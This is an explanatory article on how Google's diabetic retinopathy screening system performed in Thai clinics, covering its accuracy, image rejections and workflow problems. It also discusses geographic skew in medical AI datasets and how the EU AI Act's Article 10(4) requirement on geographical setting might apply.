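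The system's sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 96.8%, compared with 73.4% for the local graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 95.6% against 98.0%. Sensitivity also varied by region, which the overall figures don't show. The system's ranged from 89.3% to 99.3%, and the graders' from 40.7% to 91.4%.

The true sensitivity was probably lower for both the system and the local graders. A panel of retina specialists from Thailand, India and the United States settled cases where the two disagreed about referable disease. Where they agreed, the researchers mostly accepted their answer, so a case that both missed usually counted as having no referable disease. The panel checked a sample of these images and supported the shared answer about 96% of the time.

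Most of the pictures showed no referable disease, so even rare mistakes shared by the system and the grader add up. If both missed disease in 1% of 20,000 pictures, they would have missed 200 cases, and the whole collection had only about 3,000. When the researchers extrapolated from the sample, the system's sensitivity fell from 96.8% to 86.2%, still higher than the graders', which fell to 61.1%.

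### Eleven clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used the system with patients. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani, near Bangkok, and Chiang Mai, in the north (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). They interviewed the nurses and watched them screen patients.

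Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking pictures to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks. Answers usually came one to two weeks later. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, puts the whole wait at up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

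It often gave no result. Google had designed the system to reject pictures below a certain quality, because blur or a dark patch can hide signs of disease, and it rejected more than a fifth of the clinics' pictures. Several conditions in the clinics contributed to this or slowed the work in other ways:

- **Lighting:** Rooms differed, and nurses often took pictures in poor light. Many clinics in the national programme use cameras that work without eye drops to widen the pupil. With such a camera, the patient's pupil has to widen naturally in a dim room. In a bright room it stays small, so less light reaches the retina and the picture comes out dark.
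- **Time pressure:** Nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, which left little time to retake a bad picture.
- **Connections:** Each picture had to go to a remote server for analysis. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had managed to screen only ten in the first two hours.

Cameras may also have contributed to the rejections. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, a study of pictures from the Thai programme, lists cameras with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. But Beede's account and the magazine article attribute the rejections to lighting and haste, and neither compares rejection rates between cameras.

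At first, the study's rules required patients whose pictures the system rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. For people who lived far from a hospital, this could mean a long journey and the loss of a day's pay, and some had no car. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected pictures in which they could see no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted.

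The nurses may have been wrong about whether some pictures were good enough. In the 2019 study, the specialist panel reviewed pictures where the system and the local grader disagreed about whether grading was possible, and sided with the system 70.9% of the time. A looser quality threshold would have spared some patients the journey but also produced results from pictures that specialists considered unreadable.

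The researchers therefore left the threshold alone and had eye specialists review the rejected pictures together with the patients' medical records, referring only patients who seemed to need it. This took some of the specialist time the system was meant to save, but it avoided unnecessary trips.

When the system did give a result, nurses could refer patients straight away. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own. Some nurses also hoped to use the results to persuade doctors who, as one nurse said, "don't believe us."

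### Covering a country and covering its conditions

The 2019 test covered Thailand about as well as a test can, with random selection, every health region and real pictures from the national programme. It did not cover the conditions in which nurses would use the system. Some of these, such as a slow internet connection or a 100 km journey, cannot appear in a collection of photographs.

The programme's archive contained many poor pictures, but the researchers excluded pictures that the system or the local grader had judged ungradable from the accuracy figures. When they chose the sample size, they had allowed for about 20% of pictures being ungradable. The table compares the share of ungradable pictures in each collection.

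| Pictures | Not gradable | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| French hospitals, 2016 test | 0.2% | Panel of eye doctors |
| American screening sites, 2016 test | 11.6% | Panel of eye doctors |
| American and Indian training pictures, 2016 | 24.9% | Eye doctors and trainees |
| Thai national programme, 2019 test | 15.3% | System, local grader or both |
| Thai clinics, 2020 fieldwork | More than 20% | System |

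The rows are not strictly comparable, because different people applied different standards, but they show how much the share varies between places and that the French hospitals were an exception. The magazine article suggests that the system rejected so many pictures because Google had trained it on high-quality scans. This explanation does not fit the 2016 training collection, in which doctors found a quarter of the pictures they checked less than fully gradable.

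The published specificity leaves out rejected pictures, which could cause more unnecessary referrals than wrong answers do. If the system rejected 20% of all pictures and was as accurate on the rest as in the 2019 test, then among 1,000 pictures of eyes without referable disease, it would reject 200 and wrongly flag about 35 of the other 800. If every rejection led to a referral, as the original rules required, rejected pictures would cause nearly six times as many unnecessary trips as wrong answers.

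Sensitivity changes in the same way. Of 1,000 pictures with the disease, the system would flag about 774, miss 26 and return no result for 200. The published 96.8% covers only the 800 pictures it graded. Of all 1,000, about 77% would get a correct result on the spot. The real figure could be higher or lower, because disease may be more or less common in pictures the system rejects.

To evaluate performance across conditions as well as countries, developers could publish each clinic's accuracy and its share of rejected pictures. A clinic with a bright room and one old camera would then stand out, as poorly served regions do in regional scores. Beede and colleagues recommend studying how staff and patients use a system, as well as measuring its accuracy, before it spreads widely. Such studies would also uncover problems that a picture dataset can't contain, such as slow connections.

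### Accuracy with patients in the clinics

The fieldwork ran alongside a larger accuracy study, apparently the one reported in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). Nine primary care sites used the system on patients due for screening between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its result and referral advice during the visit. As a safety measure, a retina specialist from the region also read every image.

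The researchers considered 7,940 patients and included 7,651 in the analysis. The study measured how well the system detected vision-threatening disease, a more advanced stage than the referable disease in the earlier tests. For the 2019 study, the table uses the closest category, which was severe or worse retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina.

| | 2019, stored pictures | 2022, patients in clinics |
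|---|---|---|
| System's sensitivity | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| System's specificity | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| People's sensitivity | 63.5% | 84.8% |
| People's specificity | 99.7% | 95.5% |

The first column is for the programme's ordinary graders and the second is for retina specialists. The system found more of the advanced disease than the specialists did. This difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.024), and specificity was practically the same.

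The system lost little accuracy between the archive and the clinic. The 95% interval for its sensitivity in the clinics was 87.1% to 95.0%, which includes the 93.6% measured on the archive. Specificity fell by more than chance would explain, with false alarms rising from 1.8% to 4.6% of people without advanced disease. Differences in how the two studies chose patients and determined the correct diagnoses may explain some of the change.

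In all, 2,412 patients (31.5%) got a referral. This includes people with ungradable pictures or poor sight, so it is not the share with eye disease. The referral rate is more useful than the sensitivity for deciding how many hospital appointments a programme like this would need, and it cannot be worked out from the archive test.

The study confirms that the system could read retinal images from Thai patients. The problems Beede and colleagues described in the clinics came from images the system rejected and from the workflow around it. The 2022 paper therefore warns that screening programmes must take local conditions and workflows into account.

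### The programme up to 2026

The system, which Google calls ARDA, received a European CE mark in 2018 through Verily, a sister company. According to the MIT Technology Review article, that clearance also covered Thailand. But when Google licensed the system in October 2024 to Thailand's Perceptra and two companies for India, the three firms still needed local approvals before bringing it into routine care. They aimed to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years in communities with few resources.

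Thailand's share is about 1 million screenings, according to Google (2025), which also put the number of Thais with diabetes at 6 million. One million screenings over ten years is 100,000 a year. If the ministry still wants to screen 60% of patients annually, or 3.6 million people, the programme would cover less than 3% of them.

Google's own lessons from the project match the fieldwork. Its *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* warns that good results in a controlled setting do not guarantee the same performance in clinics, and that training data should reflect the picture quality found there. It also advises monitoring the system after launch, because patients and surroundings can change.

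Hassidim and Chou (March 2026) reported in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the system had provided more than a million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia. Patients can get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. Google gave one total for the three countries and no rejection rate, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether Thai clinics now get results for a larger share of their pictures than in 2020.

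Thailand is also promoting AI eye screening on a larger scale. Sanook's *สธ.-ไบเออร์ ดัน AI คัดกรองโรคจอประสาทตา* (2026), a November press release, describes a plan by the health ministry and the drug company Bayer to use AI to screen 4 million people for retinal disease. The plan may not involve Google's system.

Screening protects sight only if patients who need treatment reach a specialist. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up as a comparison group. The same may not be true of Thai patients who live 100 km from a hospital.

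### Where the patients in medical datasets live

Few medical systems are tested as broadly as the Thai one. In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020), Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz summarise a count they published in JAMA. They found 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that had used American patients' data to train a deep-learning system for diagnosis. In 56 of them, they could identify the state that at least one group of patients came from.

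California appeared in 22 of the 56 studies, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. Pennsylvania came next with five. Texas appeared in one, and 34 states, including Florida, appeared in none. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) adds that 71% of the studies used patients from at least one of the top three states, and about 60% used patients only from those three.

The policy summary goes further, saying that the vast majority of the health data came from three states. The count does not support this because it is a count of studies, which can have a hundred patients or a hundred thousand. The other 18 studies used only groups that spanned several states, so they were probably more varied. If none of them relied on the top three states, the share of all 74 studies that did would be about 54% instead of 71%.

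The researchers did not test whether the systems worked worse in the missing states. Altman suggested they might, because diet, weather and exposure to pollution vary with geography. The Thai results are a reason not to assume a large drop in accuracy, since a system trained on pictures of American and Indian eyes read Thai ones well. But systems that read eye pictures may transfer to new places unusually easily, and results could differ for diseases that depend more on diet or local infections.

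A 2026 review of 171 studies with 209,772 patients, *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, shows a similar skew worldwide. Of the 164 studies that reported a location, 47 used patients from China, 31 from the United States, 11 from Britain and 10 from South Korea. High-income and upper-middle-income countries supplied 95.1% of the patient groups, lower-middle-income countries 4.9% and low-income countries none. Within China and the United States, most patients came from richer regions or cities.

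Thailand is an upper-middle-income country, so a Thai study falls within the 95.1%. The 2019 test would look like good coverage in a count by country or income group, which would not separate a Bangkok hospital from a crowded clinic in Chiang Mai. Such counts still help identify countries with no data at all, which is a more basic problem.

Other types of medical images are also unevenly distributed across regions. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, another 2026 review, found that about three quarters of public abdominal CT datasets came from the United States, Canada and Europe.

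*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined the evidence behind commercial systems for analysing eye images that are on sale in Europe, Australia and the United States. The studies it covered used 192 datasets from 31 countries, and a quarter of the datasets (48) came from low- and middle-income countries. China had 27 of these and India 15, leaving only about six for the other low- and middle-income countries. Only about half of the 192 datasets included information on patients' age or sex.

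Nearly half of the 192 were existing public datasets. In eight cases, the test pictures came from the Messidor collections, which include the 1,748 French pictures that Google used in 2016. Doctors had judged all but three of those pictures fully gradable, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a system will work in a clinic where one picture in five is too dark or blurred to read.

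## The EU AI Act's requirement on geographical setting

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to use data that suit the geographic setting where people will use the systems. The requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and its wording leaves a lot of room for argument about what developers have to do.

### Which systems are high-risk

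The Act classes a system as high-risk because of either the product it belongs to or the purpose it serves. Under the product route, the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment. Medical devices are among these products, so an eye-screening system like Google's would probably qualify. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed what counts as a safety component to exclude functions that only assist users or make a product more convenient.

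The other route is a list of sensitive uses, including employment, credit, education and welfare (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). A provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, can declare that a system on this list is not high-risk. It must write down its reasons before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see them.

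Tools that label household photos, identify wildlife or filter social media posts are normally in neither group. The Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle approval law, under which Tesla sought its European exemptions.

### What Articles 10(4) and 42(1) require

The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current rules on training, validation and test data. Under paragraph 3, data sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible. Paragraph 4 adds that, as far as the system's intended purpose requires, they must take account of the particular characteristics of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is meant to be used. The 2026 amendments left both paragraphs unchanged.

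Providers must also keep track of where their data came from, check for possible biases, and identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them. If a system does not involve training a model, these rules apply only to its test data.

Under Article 42(1), a system is presumed to meet Article 10(4) if it was "trained and tested on data reflecting" the setting where it is intended to be used, according to the European Commission's *Article 42* page. An authority that disagreed would presumably have to explain why the data do not reflect that setting.

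The presumption of compliance requires suitable training data as well as suitable test data. If Thailand were in the EU, Google's eye-screening system might not qualify, because its training pictures came from the United States and India, even though there is good evidence that it could read Thai ones. A system trained and tested entirely on Thai pictures would qualify even if it performed badly, because neither article sets a minimum score. The Act covers accuracy separately, in Article 15. A provider without the presumption can still comply with Article 10(4), but has to demonstrate compliance itself.

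### What counts as a setting

Neither article mentions countries, so a setting could be a country, a region within one or a type of place. Testing under each definition would have caught some failures and missed others. Testing by country would have shown that a detector trained on German cars drew boxes of the wrong size around American ones, but not that a driving model did several times worse in one district of Singapore than in another. In the Thai clinics, the type of place mattered, since many of the rejected pictures were taken in rooms that were too bright.

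The provider has a lot of control over which setting counts, because the setting depends on the system's intended purpose. *Article 10 Data and data governance*, an annotated copy of the rules, includes the Act's definition of that term: the use the provider intends, including the conditions described in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A company could therefore specify that its eye-screening system is only for darkened rooms and trained photographers, and collect test pictures only from such clinics. But because advertising also counts, a company that markets its system to every clinic in Poland can't easily rely on a restriction that appears only in the manual.

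Article 10 also does not specify how many examples a provider needs or how to decide whether data are representative enough. On a lenient reading, a provider could "take into account" a new country by explaining in writing why its existing data are suitable, but on a strict reading it would need examples from that country. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 do not settle this, because they cover only which systems are high-risk. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), guidance on the duties themselves was still to come.

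An average score could probably satisfy Article 10 as written, since the article regulates data and does not prescribe how to report results. Paragraph 3 also allows several data sets to meet the criteria in combination. The duty to look for bias is a reason to go beyond an average, which can hide a bad result for one group. But that duty covers only biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. Napolitano describes a draft standard on bias that starts from the grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. These include ethnic origin and language, but not the region where someone lives. A provider could perhaps follow the draft without calculating a score by region.

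*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives EU-funded researchers a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system could affect people's rights. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale and do not average across rights. A serious threat to one right therefore can't be averaged away by small threats to others. The method assesses each right separately, but not each place, so an assessor could still overlook a badly served region.

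### A recruitment tool sold in a third country

Suppose a company builds a tool that ranks job applications. It trains and tests it on applications from Germany and the Netherlands, then sells it in Austria as well. Recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so the tool is high-risk.

The company could argue that its data from Germany already reflect the setting because Austrians also apply in German. An Austrian authority could answer that the setting includes Austrian qualifications. Austria has five-year technical secondary schools, known as HTLs, with no close equivalent in Germany, and a tool trained on applications from Germany might rank their graduates too low. The wording of Article 10(4) supports either argument.

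Whichever reading is right, the company has to document where its applications came from and its assumption that German applications can stand in for Austrian ones. It also has to say whether the lack of Austrian data is a gap and, if so, how it will address that gap. The simplest way to test the assumption is to try the tool on some Austrian applications.

Suppose the original test had 600 qualified German applicants and 400 qualified Dutch applicants. The tool shortlisted 85% of the Germans and 80% of the Dutch, for an overall rate of 83%. The company now adds 50 qualified Austrians, and the tool shortlists 36 of them, or 72%. This lowers the overall rate only to 82.5%. The Austrian rate looks worse, but its margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true rate could be as high as the Dutch one.

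Reliably detecting a drop from 83% to 73% takes about 265 qualified applicants from each country, according to the sample-size formula applied earlier to GeoDE. If one applicant in five is qualified, someone has to assess more than 1,300 Austrian applications to find that many. Article 10 does not specify whether 50, 265 or no qualified Austrian applicants would be enough.

The company also has to choose what to measure. Napolitano gives the example of 100 job applicants in blue shoes, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 in red shoes, of whom 20 are. A tool could count as treating the groups equally if it recommends 30 people from each, or if it recommends 80% of the qualified people in each, which is 40 and 16. When the groups differ like this, no realistic tool can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness. Similarly, if the tool shortlists a quarter of applicants in both Germany and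 Austria, the company can report equal treatment even though the tool misses more of the qualified Austrians.

Under the draft standard, the company would have to justify its choice of measure and set its error tolerances before testing. It would record both in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The standard would require tests of the data and the tool's output, but only recommend testing the effects on real applicants.

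No outside body would have to check any of this before the tool went on sale, because developers assess most systems on the list of sensitive uses themselves. Once it was on sale, Austrian authorities could ask for the documentation, the number of Austrian applications in each data set, the score for each country and the company's reasons for treating Germany and Austria as one setting. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, could request documents through those authorities.

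*The Article 10 verification gap*, a comment submitted on the Commission's draft guidelines, argues that authorities receive a written declaration about the data but have no technical means of verifying it. This seems too pessimistic, because Article 74 of the Act also gives authorities access to the data sets. But access to German and Dutch data would not show how the tool handles Austrians. To find that out, authorities would need to test the tool on Austrian applications the company had never seen.

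Rejected applicants, such as an engineer from an HTL, would be in a weaker position because they would see only the rejection. Napolitano points out that they have no right to know in advance which measure of fairness a provider chose or what errors it considers acceptable.

### New dates and late standards

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules as follows:

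| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system anywhere in the EU before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The explanatory part of the amending law refers to the first sale in the EU as a whole, not in each country. A recruitment tool first sold in Germany in November 2027 could therefore apparently be sold in Austria in 2029 without the company ever having to consider Austrian applicants under Article 10(4).

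Lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to unprepared national authorities and late technical standards. A harmonised standard describes how to meet a legal requirement. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to comply with that requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

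In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on AI standards that did well in public consultation. The first draft to go through consultation, on quality management, drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026). A revised version became the first harmonised standard under the Act in October 2026 and was the only one as of that month.

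Two draft standards matter most for geographic skew. prEN 18284, on data, is meant to define how to measure whether a data set is representative, so it may determine what Article 10 requires in practice. prEN 18283, on bias, opened for public comment in October 2026. The committee had hoped to send both to the Commission by mid-June.

The drafting is confidential, so outsiders cannot easily find out how the committee will interpret words like "representative". On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

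### Small firms and small markets

A strict reading of Article 10(4) would burden small firms and small countries the most. The number of applicants needed for a reliable test does not depend on a country's population, so a test in Malta needs as many as one in Germany. Germany has roughly 150 times as many people, so a company can spread the cost over far more customers there. Some firms would not sell in Malta, leaving Maltese employers with fewer tools to choose from.

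The amending law acknowledges that the Act's burden has been heavier than expected. It gives all small and medium-sized firms the simpler quality-management rules that previously applied only to the very smallest, along with priority access to a regulatory sandbox run by the EU's AI Office. Companies can try out systems there under official supervision, but neither measure reduces the amount of test data a firm needs.

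Article 10(4) applies only as far as the intended purpose requires, so it does not demand a separate data set for each of the 27 member states. A firm can argue that several countries share the features that matter, then check that argument with a small sample. About 35 qualified applicants per country would be enough to detect a drop from 83% to 53%, the kind of failure an employer most needs to know about. The test would miss smaller gaps, so a firm that relied on it should not claim that its tool works equally well everywhere.

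Dropping the requirement would shift the burden to applicants in the small country, where even a large failure hardly changes the firm's average score. A national authority could reduce the burden for everyone by collecting one set of local applications and testing every firm's tool on it. It would have to keep the applications private so that firms could not tune their tools to the test.
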